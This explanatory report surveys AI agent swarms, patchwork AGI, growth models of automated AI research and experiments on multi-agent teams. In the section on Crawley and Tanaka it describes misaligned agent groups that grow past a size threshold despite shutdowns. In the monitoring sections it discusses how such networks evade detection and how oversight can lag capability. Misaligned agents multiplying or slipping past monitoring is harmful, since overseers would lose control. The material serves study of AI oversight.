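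The operator can also create a jump in capability without a new model, by moving existing computers onto one task. Forethought gives the example of a user who uses 100,000 times the normal amount of inference on a few important tasks and reaches the level of the next generation of models. In early 2025, many methods of using extra inference stopped helping long before that point, but developers were quickly finding better ones. OpenAI concentrated its computing in this way when it put 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem.

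Size can also have a threshold effect when a group's success determines whether it grows. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a group of misaligned agents that try to add members while losing some to shutdowns and exhausted budgets. If the agents work separately, gains and losses both rise in proportion to their number, so the group's size doesn't affect whether it grows. If they cooperate, their chance of success increases with group size, so a small group shrinks while a large enough group of identical agents grows.

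In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but would need to succeed 20% of the time to maintain its size. Each doubling of the group reduces its failure rate by only about 2.4%, yet the group starts to grow once it passes about 463 agents. This threshold is very sensitive to the benefit of cooperation. If each doubling cut failures by 4.7% instead, the threshold would fall to about 86. The model also assumes that resources never run out and that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones, both of which favour growth. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any present group is near such a threshold. They argue that tests on small groups can miss it, and note that OpenAI's published tests of agent teams on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents.

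### Patchwork AGI

Copies of one model all have the same skills, but connecting different agents could add skills that no single agent has. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind build on this idea to argue that a network of narrower agents might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before any single system does. They call this the patchwork hypothesis, and they define AGI as a system that can perform any task that people routinely can. Most safety methods assume instead that one developer will build AGI as a single system and can test it before release.

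Agents differ in their tools, the data they can reach and their scaffolding, which is the software that gives a model its instructions and controls its steps. Scaffolding that improves an agent at one kind of work often makes it worse at others, so agents specialise. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of specialised agents producing a financial report. One agent plans the job and asks a second to find company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse them, and the first assembles the report.

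Prices encourage this division of labour. Using the best model for every task is expensive, so businesses buy cheaper agents that are good enough for a particular job. An agent that lacks a skill can buy it from another agent or hire a person for a narrow task. Shared standards make such deals easier. The Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to outside tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate. The network stays sparse if connecting agents is costly, but Tomašev and colleagues think that if standards bring that cost close to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it, including the controlled markets they propose.

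A network of AI agents could gain abilities abruptly with no new model, because a long job fails if any handover between agents fails. If a job passes through ten agents and each handover works 80% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 11% of the time. At 95% it succeeds about 60% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. A better standard for handing over work could therefore turn a job that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Jobs differ in length and difficulty, so most improvements would make them feasible a few at a time. An improvement that affected every job at once could have a more sudden effect. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a new orchestrator, a program that assigns tasks to agents and tools, might have that effect.

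Changes to the software around a model can have large effects. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that one model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. The model itself was unchanged, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens as before. This result supports only part of the hypothesis, because the changes improved a single agent's memory and did not connect several agents.

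General models also weaken the case for a patchwork, because a network of specialists has less to add as single models fill in their own gaps. The same guide describes how a single GPT-5.6 agent can write its own code to retrieve 100 filings, filter them and pick out the relevant transactions, which covers most of the financial example. Tomašev and colleagues write that most models cannot complete software tasks longer than about three hours, but the strongest models now often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. A network of general agents may still be able to do things that none of its members can, but it would be extending general intelligence rather than producing it for the first time.

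### Why a patchwork would be hard to notice

A developer can test a model before releasing it, but no one releases a network of agents as a whole, so there is no equivalent point for testing it. The network's abilities depend on which agents are connected, and each company sees only its own part of the traffic. Gharbawi, in *The gathering swarm*, a 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, warned that benchmarks for individual agents could miss intelligence that develops gradually through their interactions. Gharbawi also reported the objection that the parts of such a system might develop conflicting goals and never act as one.

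Tomašev and colleagues accept that a patchwork AGI may not arrive at a clear moment. They propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would also map which agents communicate with each other and look for an "intelligence core", a stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information. These signs are ambiguous because even an ordinary supply chain makes things that none of its firms could make alone. Overseers would have to judge whether the network's abilities were broad enough to count as general. Clusters are also difficult to follow because agents can be short-lived, and their operators can delete, copy or replace them.

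The tools for such monitoring are at an early stage. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes institutions for an economy of agents and acknowledges that its design monitors individual agents and pairs but cannot detect a cluster that is becoming an intelligence core.

### The case for gradual change

Companies already sell pooled AI systems. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes how xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and Anthropic's Claude Research were both running several copies of a model on one request by August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* documentation describes a trial feature for developers in which one copy directs several others on tasks that divide cleanly. Competitors and security teams gain experience with each generation of these systems before the next one arrives. But most of that experience is with small groups, and it may be a poor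 guide to what 10,000 agents can do.

Cost also slows the spread of pooling. Claude Research used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. Customers who have to pay for that many tokens will use groups of agents mainly for valuable work, and if demand for computing keeps outrunning supply, large models will become more expensive to run. These costs make a sudden change across the whole economy less likely, but they do much less to prevent a jump in capability at a company that owns its chips and cares a great deal about one result.

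Coordination is also a skill that a capable model may lack. *SwarmResearch* (2026) describes a system where one model directs coding agents by choosing which earlier solution each should build on. The system beat another multi-agent method on 10 of 15 tasks and tied on two. In one version, the researchers used Minimax-M2.5 for the workers but had the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 direct them, because Minimax-M2.5 struggled even with this restricted choice. An operator with thousands of copies of a weak coordinator may therefore gain little from them until a better coordinator becomes available.

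### Training agents to work together

Early multi-agent products relied on instructions that people wrote by hand. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Research, for example, assigned some agents to searching and others to citations, and specified how many to start for different kinds of task. Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that developers would replace such rules with training, just as training had removed the need to tell a model to think step by step. Agents would then learn when to call on others, how to divide a job and how to avoid undoing each other's work. Epoch AI expected major announcements within a year or two.

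Several models trained to coordinate other agents appeared within a year. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 subordinate agents, and raised the limit to 300 with K2.6 (Zhang, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*). In August 2026, OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.6 to coordinate multiple agents.

Training of this kind is difficult because a team often gets one score for its joint result, and the developer has to work out which of its many decisions contributed to that score. Zhang divides coordination into five decisions: when to start another agent, whom to give a task, what to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Among 84 papers and other sources up to May 2026, Zhang found no reinforcement-learning method that explicitly trained the decision to stop. Developers are therefore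 likely to improve coordination gradually inside the company. Outsiders would see larger steps, because every customer receives the accumulated improvements when the company releases the model.

The size of those steps will depend on whether coordination learned in small groups also works in large ones. Developers can't easily train agents to coordinate at full scale. A thousand practice runs the size of the Navier–Stokes effort, at 130 billion tokens each, would take about 1.4 times as much computation as the whole training run in the example above, even before counting the computation needed for the model to learn from them. If agents trained in groups of 100 also cooperate well in groups of 10,000, an operator could get a sudden gain in capability just by adding computers. If they don't, each increase in size will bring new coordination problems, and progress will be slower and easier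 to anticipate.

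## Growth models of automated research

A company can assign many AI agents to AI research. If the agents find a way to run models with less computing power, the same computers can run more agents, and the larger group can look for the next improvement. Economists already had equations for how the number of researchers affects technological progress, and several papers in 2026 applied them to this loop. Their results depend heavily on how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time.

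### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI could speed up its own development. AI can help design better chips, but the factories that make them take years to build. It can also improve software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that turn computing power into capable models. A company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, so software improvements can speed up further AI research much sooner than chip improvements can.

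Parts of this loop already exist. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its research and development work that AI systems did largely on their own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If AI systems reached expert level and cost no more to run than today's, a single leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

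### The standard equation

Most of these models start from one equation:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · L^λ.

A is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much work at a given level of ability. L is the number of researchers, human or artificial, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ, the parallelization penalty, determines how much research speeds up when more researchers work at once. The exponent β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

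If λ = 0.5, multiplying the number of researchers by 10,000 makes research 10,000^0.5 = 100 times as fast. With λ = 1, research would be 10,000 times as fast, and with λ = 0.3, only about 16 times.

A single increase in the workforce raises the growth rate only temporarily. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, c · L^λ · A^(−β), which falls as A rises. With β = 1, growth returns to its old rate once A has increased 100-fold. If A had been doubling every 4.5 months before the new researchers arrived, they would produce that 100-fold gain in a little over six months, compared with two and a half years at the old pace.

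Growth can keep accelerating only if the workforce also keeps growing. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to the efficiency of the software, so L = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and each improvement speeds up the next. This condition is equivalent to r > 1, where r = λ/β. If r = 1, A grows exponentially at a constant rate, and if r < 1, growth slows down even though AI does all the research.

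The ratio r also measures how many times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With r = 1.4, doubling the effort raises efficiency 2.6-fold, so the company can run 2.6 times as many researchers. It needs only twice as many to complete the next doubling of effort in the same time, so progress speeds up. With r = 0.8, the workforce grows only 1.7-fold and progress slows.

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. Each doubling of A then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at the original rate takes five weeks. The equation makes A infinite at 19 months, which is impossible, so it must fail before then.

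Two research fields can have the same r but accelerate at very different speeds, because the speed depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.5 and r is unchanged, β is about 0.36. Progress then takes about 44 months to become ten times as fast, compared with 17 months under Chan and colleagues' values.

### Estimates of r and λ

Researchers usually estimate r from past growth. If A grows at a steady rate, the extra researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Therefore, r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with research inputs and efficiency that both triple each year, which gives r = 1.

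*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
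| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Cost of running models at fixed performance, combined with training estimates | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central values are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The data behind the estimates are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which can miss contributions from neighbouring fields. Most estimates use the computation needed to train a model, although the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the computation needed to run one.

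A more serious difficulty is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Some algorithms give large gains only in very large training runs, so part of what looks like better software may come from more chips. In one study that Tadepalli uses, efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, but improvements that don't depend on scale account for only about 2.6-fold. If researchers had to rely on those improvements alone, r would be around 0.1. Most estimates also err in the other direction, because they leave out gains from better tools and from further training after a model's main training run.

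The evidence on λ is weaker still. Data from steady growth can identify only the ratio of λ to β, and data in which research effort changed sharply are scarce. In Chan and colleagues' example, λ is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, and having 10,000 times as many makes it about 400,000 times as fast. This is hard to believe, because people working at the same time often duplicate one another's efforts. Tadepalli's model, like most, caps λ at 1. These figures all come from the history of human research, and AI agents may duplicate one another's work more or less than people do.

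### Trammell's objection

The standard equation puts no limit on how fast research can go. Even with λ = 0.5, a company could do a year's research in ten minutes if it had 2.8 billion times as many researchers. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds.

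More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. Two research teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one team would have, whereas doubling the inputs to a factory at least doubles its output, because a second factory can make the same goods again.

Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". Examples include an accurate simulator of a production line, which lets engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In this model, effective research effort is the smaller of the number of researchers available and the number that present tools can put to good use. If a company can run ten million AI researchers but can usefully coordinate only 100,000, making each one cheaper to run doesn't speed up research until the tools improve.

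The outcome then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in research inputs, the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

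Two main things limit how much AI research can be done in parallel. First, experiments contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not make each one finish sooner. Amdahl's law describes the same limit for a single job. Second, AI researchers have to find plans that don't repeat one another, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. They can't avoid this by running every possible experiment, because a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings even if each parameter were a single bit.

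Trammell expects that the change from human to machine researchers could bring a large jump in how many can work together, because copies share their knowledge from the start. But there would still be a limit, and a fast-growing workforce could eventually reach it. The similarity that makes copies easy to coordinate can also slow research. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

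Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but objects to inferring this, and especially its date, from past growth. In Trammell's view, a shortage of researchers usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to divide their work. If so, the historical data come from below the limit on dividing research work and are little help in locating it. Chan and colleagues accept that the standard model may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour, since economists have tested it mainly against growth of a few percent a year.

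Trammell proposes an experiment to find how many AI agents can usefully work on one problem at once. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. They would measure how much each group achieved in a fixed time, note the group size at which added agents mostly duplicated work or got in each other's way, and test how far better coordination tools raised it. The time is fixed because longer projects also slow down as they use up the easy ideas, and the experiment has to separate this from the effect of crowding. However, a small model trains quickly, so the results could overstate how many agents could usefully work on frontier models, whose training runs can take three months or more.

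### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback loop in AI research is now, while people still do much of the work. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI research improves. Acceleration could also become self-sustaining without full automation, if each new model helps researchers enough.

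Their condition multiplies the strengths of the links in the loop. Each link is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The loop sustains itself if

(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from AI capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1.

If any link is weak, the product is small and the acceleration dies out. Cunningham and colleagues set the first link, which is the same quantity as r, at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and estimate the last link at about 6.5. For the acceleration to continue, the middle link must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7,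 so adopting the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

The gain so far appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff more recently estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues think was very likely too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

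This result depends on setting r at 1. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency rises threefold a year, but one estimate they cite is tenfold. With the tenfold figure and everything else the same, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so a gain of 9% a point would exceed it. Newer models also help with research much more than older ones did, which the average over 16 points does not show. The calculation is only weak evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, and it does not rule out that the next few models will make it so.

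An acceleration could also be short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is better at some parts of research than others. They also think AI could advance quickly in areas where computers can check the results, such as mathematics and software, but more slowly in less orderly work.

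### Efficiency and capability

The standard equation treats a better AI model as more researchers, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's growth model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per chip.

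An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back everything else. If people have to do 10% of tasks, and no task can make up for a shortage of another, unlimited AI labour makes research at most ten times as productive, as in Amdahl's law. With the partial substitution that Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370 times. It rises to about 130,000 times if people have to do only 1% of tasks, so small changes in the last few percent can change the limit greatly.

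If only capability improves, AI can take over more tasks, but the AI workforce stops growing, so the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

Tadepalli estimates capability growth using time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds half the time. Horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still had to do.

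Capability appears to be growing fast enough. Its version of r is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, r is 1.07, barely above the threshold. In 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs from their plausible ranges, capability grew fast enough in 85%, efficiency in 56%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for uncertain inputs. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust finding. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

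### Experiments and chips

Researchers usually have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for experiments and each experiment occupies 100 of them for a day. It can run 1,000 experiments a day whether it has 10,000 AI researchers or 10 million. The extra researchers can help only by choosing better experiments or finding ways to make them smaller.

The need for computing power to run experiments could be a large constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Tadepalli's simulations omit this constraint and include only the computing power that runs AI researchers. An attempt to measure how easily researchers can replace experimental computing power was inconclusive.

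If experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve, the limited data suggest that better software cannot cause an explosion on fixed hardware, according to Chan and colleagues. A more efficient algorithm reduces the compute an experiment needs, but it also makes the best model the hardware can train larger in effect, so the next round needs bigger experiments. This obstacle largely disappears if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. They can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but it is unclear how far this method extends.

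OpenAI's use of AI agents for research is growing quickly. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that by mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Fortune (2026) reported that the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing to run agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have been no more than 1% at the start of the year.

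The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began tracking it. But counts of agents, dollars and experiments measure activity, and a hundred times as much agent labour may produce far less than a hundred times the progress. OpenAI also added chips over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that OpenAI acknowledged this effect and still depended on people to steer the research. None of these figures can therefore be converted directly into a value for λ or r.

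### Research taste

If chips limit the number of experiments, the ability to choose good ones becomes more valuable. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this part of "research taste" on eight AI research problems. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent always ran the experiments on a single chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. The study also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

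The main result is a compute multiplier. A model that needs 20 hours of experiments to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. The best models' multipliers doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and every three months after that. Because the experiments ran one after another, a higher multiplier also saves time. Better taste could therefore ease one of the limits Trammell describes, by reducing the number of rounds research needs.

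Jaffe and Sherburn then put their result into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress. Some of its simulations produce a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's original settings assumed that taste doubles with every gain of about 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the benchmark suggested a doubling every 4.6 points. Switching to the benchmark's figure raised the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%.

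The revision is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the new rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes the old assumption of about 8. The calculation also assumes that the trend since December 2025 continues, that it holds for research at much larger scales, and that models improve just as fast at choosing which problems to work on, a skill the benchmark does not test.

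Other results from the benchmark also give reasons for caution. The quality of the models' final answers doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so models have become much faster at reaching good results without pulling ahead of experts at the same rate. Many of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified combined or adapted known methods, but none contained a truly new component. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half.

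Better taste would also strengthen the loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, because each chip used for experiments would yield more progress. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if AI ran all of the research, better taste could make the loop self-sustaining for most plausible values of the other inputs. If a third of spending still went to human researchers, the loop could not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Earlier estimates suggest that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model, and that experiments use most of OpenAI's research computing. The loop would not sustain itself at a company with that budget, no matter how good its models' taste was.

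### How early an acceleration would show

Overseers would want to notice an acceleration while they still had time to respond. Li and colleagues study this problem with a random version of the standard equation, in which improvements arrive one at a time at unpredictable moments. They imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement, knows how often improvements used to arrive, and must distinguish steady growth from acceleration with at most a 5% chance of error.

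The observer gets much less warning when software improves in a few large steps than in many small ones. If each improvement raises software quality by 1%, the observer needs 130 of them. With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, this takes about 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months before the model's explosion date. If each improvement doubles software quality, the observer needs only nine, but these take about 17 months and leave less than two months.

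Real observers would be worse off, since they see product releases and selected company statistics and have to guess how much each advance contributed. Delays within the company would help them somewhat. Li and colleagues prove that if every improvement took a fixed time to reach the AI workforce, software quality in their model would never become infinite, though it would still grow faster than exponentially. With a three-month delay, a tenfold gain could become a hundredfold gain about six months later, and a ten-thousandfold gain six months after that.

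### Moving AI labour to other work

A company could assign some of its AI workforce to oversight, safety research or medicine instead of using all of it to make AI more capable. Li and colleagues calculate how much of the workforce would have to do other work to prevent an explosion.

Assigning a constant share of the workforce to other tasks only delays the explosion. If half the workforce always does something else, the remaining half still doubles whenever the whole does, so the feedback continues. With λ = 1.40, progress slows by a factor of 2^1.4, or about 2.6, so an explosion that would have come after 19 months comes after about 50.

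Moving a growing share of AI researchers off capability research can stop the acceleration. Let A now stand for software quality relative to its starting level, and suppose the share that remains on capability research shrinks as A^(−γ). The number of AI researchers on capability research then grows as A^(1−γ) rather than as A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ(1−γ)−β). This last exponent is zero when γ = 1 − 1/r. Progress is then exponential, because the number of AI researchers on capability research grows just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

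With Chan and colleagues' values, γ is about 0.28, so the company has to move 47% of its AI labour to other work by the time its software is ten times as capable as at the start, and 85% by the time it is a thousand times as capable. Applying the same formula to other estimates shows that these shares are very sensitive to r.

| Value of r | Share on other work at 10 times the starting capability | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
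|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 (Tadepalli) | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues) | 47% | 72% | 85% |
| 1.89 (Ho and Whitfill, language models) | 66% | 89% | 96% |

The company's total AI labour would have grown a thousandfold, so even with 85% of it on other work, the company would have about 146 times as much labour improving AI as it started with. It would still give up most of the speed it could have had, which would be difficult if a competitor did not do the same. A promise to spend a fixed percentage on safety would be easier to make and check, but in this model it would only provide more time. That time could still be valuable, and Li and colleagues caution that their result does not show that fixed safety spending is useless.

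Oversight can fall behind even if capability growth does not explode. Li and colleagues give an example in which capability grows only exponentially and the growing share of AI work outside capability research all goes to oversight. They assume that oversight research gets harder faster than capability research does. If both start at 1, oversight has improved about 140-fold by the time capability has improved 10,000-fold, even though 99% of the AI workforce is then working on oversight. Whether people could keep up would therefore depend on how quickly oversight research runs into diminishing returns, which Li and colleagues argue should be measured along with the size of its budget.

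## Experiments on what added agents do to performance

The history of human research gives only a poor estimate of λ, the parallelization penalty. With AI agents, researchers can test something close to it directly by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to groups of different sizes, then comparing the scores.

The measured effect of adding agents depends on whether an experiment holds total computing power fixed. If each added agent brings its own computing power, a group may do better simply because it uses more. If the group is limited to the computing power of a single agent, any gain must come from how the agents work together.

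### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams of up to four agents the same tools, instructions and total number of steps. They organised the teams in four ways:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, one agent, the orchestrator, divides up the job and checks what the others send back.
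- In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages over several rounds of debate.
- In a hybrid team, there is an orchestrator, but the workers can also message one another.

The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. The table shows success rates averaged across the models.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
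|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | About 55% (independent) |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | About 56% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | About 21% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
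| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

The relative changes ranged from a gain of 80.8% for centralised teams on financial analysis to a loss of 70% for independent teams on PlanCraft. The average over all teams and benchmarks was a loss of 0.3%.

The agents' logs suggest why the results varied so much. On financial questions, a single agent searched news, company filings and other sources one after another, and its research was too narrow. In a centralised team, one agent researched regulation and news, another studied filings, and a third looked at the company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

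PlanCraft tasks are short chains of dependent steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes one lookup, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

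Small differences in the table mean little. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench contributed only 20 tasks per combination, so hybrid teams' loss of 1.1 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified amounts to about two of the models' 160 attempts. The budgets were also equal in steps rather than tokens. By Kim and colleagues' measure of overhead, teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance.

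### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 260 results to find out when teams help. Teams helped less on tasks that a single agent already did well, which was one of the clearest patterns. When a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to lower the score. A strong agent leaves less room for improvement, and the team still has to spend effort on coordination.

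The threshold comes from two of the model's coefficients. The estimated effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. However, the 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second coefficient is exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

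Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) present the threshold as a practical rule rather than a universal principle in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The rule correctly predicted the effect of using a team in 94% of the combinations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

The averages still show exceptions on both sides of the threshold. Single agents scored about 35% on both financial analysis and Terminal-Bench, but centralised teams did much better on financial analysis and worse on Terminal-Bench. On WorkBench, the single agent scored 63%, well above the threshold, and decentralised teams still did slightly better. A low single-agent score leaves room for improvement, but a team can improve on it only if the task divides into parts.

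The full model has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning it explains about 37% of the variation in scores among combinations it was not fitted to. A much simpler model that uses only the AI model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination barely improved the predictions.

The full model is better at choosing how to organise the agents. It picked the best of the five options in 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 20% by chance and 54% for a model that used only capability. An operator could use it to organise agents for a familiar kind of work, but it is a poor basis for predicting how well a large swarm would do on a new kind of work.

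### What error amplification means

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams 4.4-fold. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

The rise in failed tasks was far smaller. Independent teams failed 63% of the time on average, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate of about 53%. The 17-fold and 4.4-fold factors had no significant effect on scores in the statistical model once it included the other measures of coordination. But the published version reports that a related effect, the amplification scaled by the single agent's score, passed a stricter statistical test.

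The scores are better evidence for the value of checking, since independent teams did worst on five of the six benchmarks. But the program that joined their outputs did not even take a vote. The comparison therefore shows that combining unchecked work is bad, but not how well independent agents would do with a good verifier.

### Groups that discuss their answers

Agents can combine their work through discussion as well as through an orchestrator. In 1913 the French engineer Max Ringelmann described how people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna looked for a similar loss in groups of 1 to 30 AI agents. Each agent answered a question alone, then saw the others' answers and could revise its own in two further rounds.

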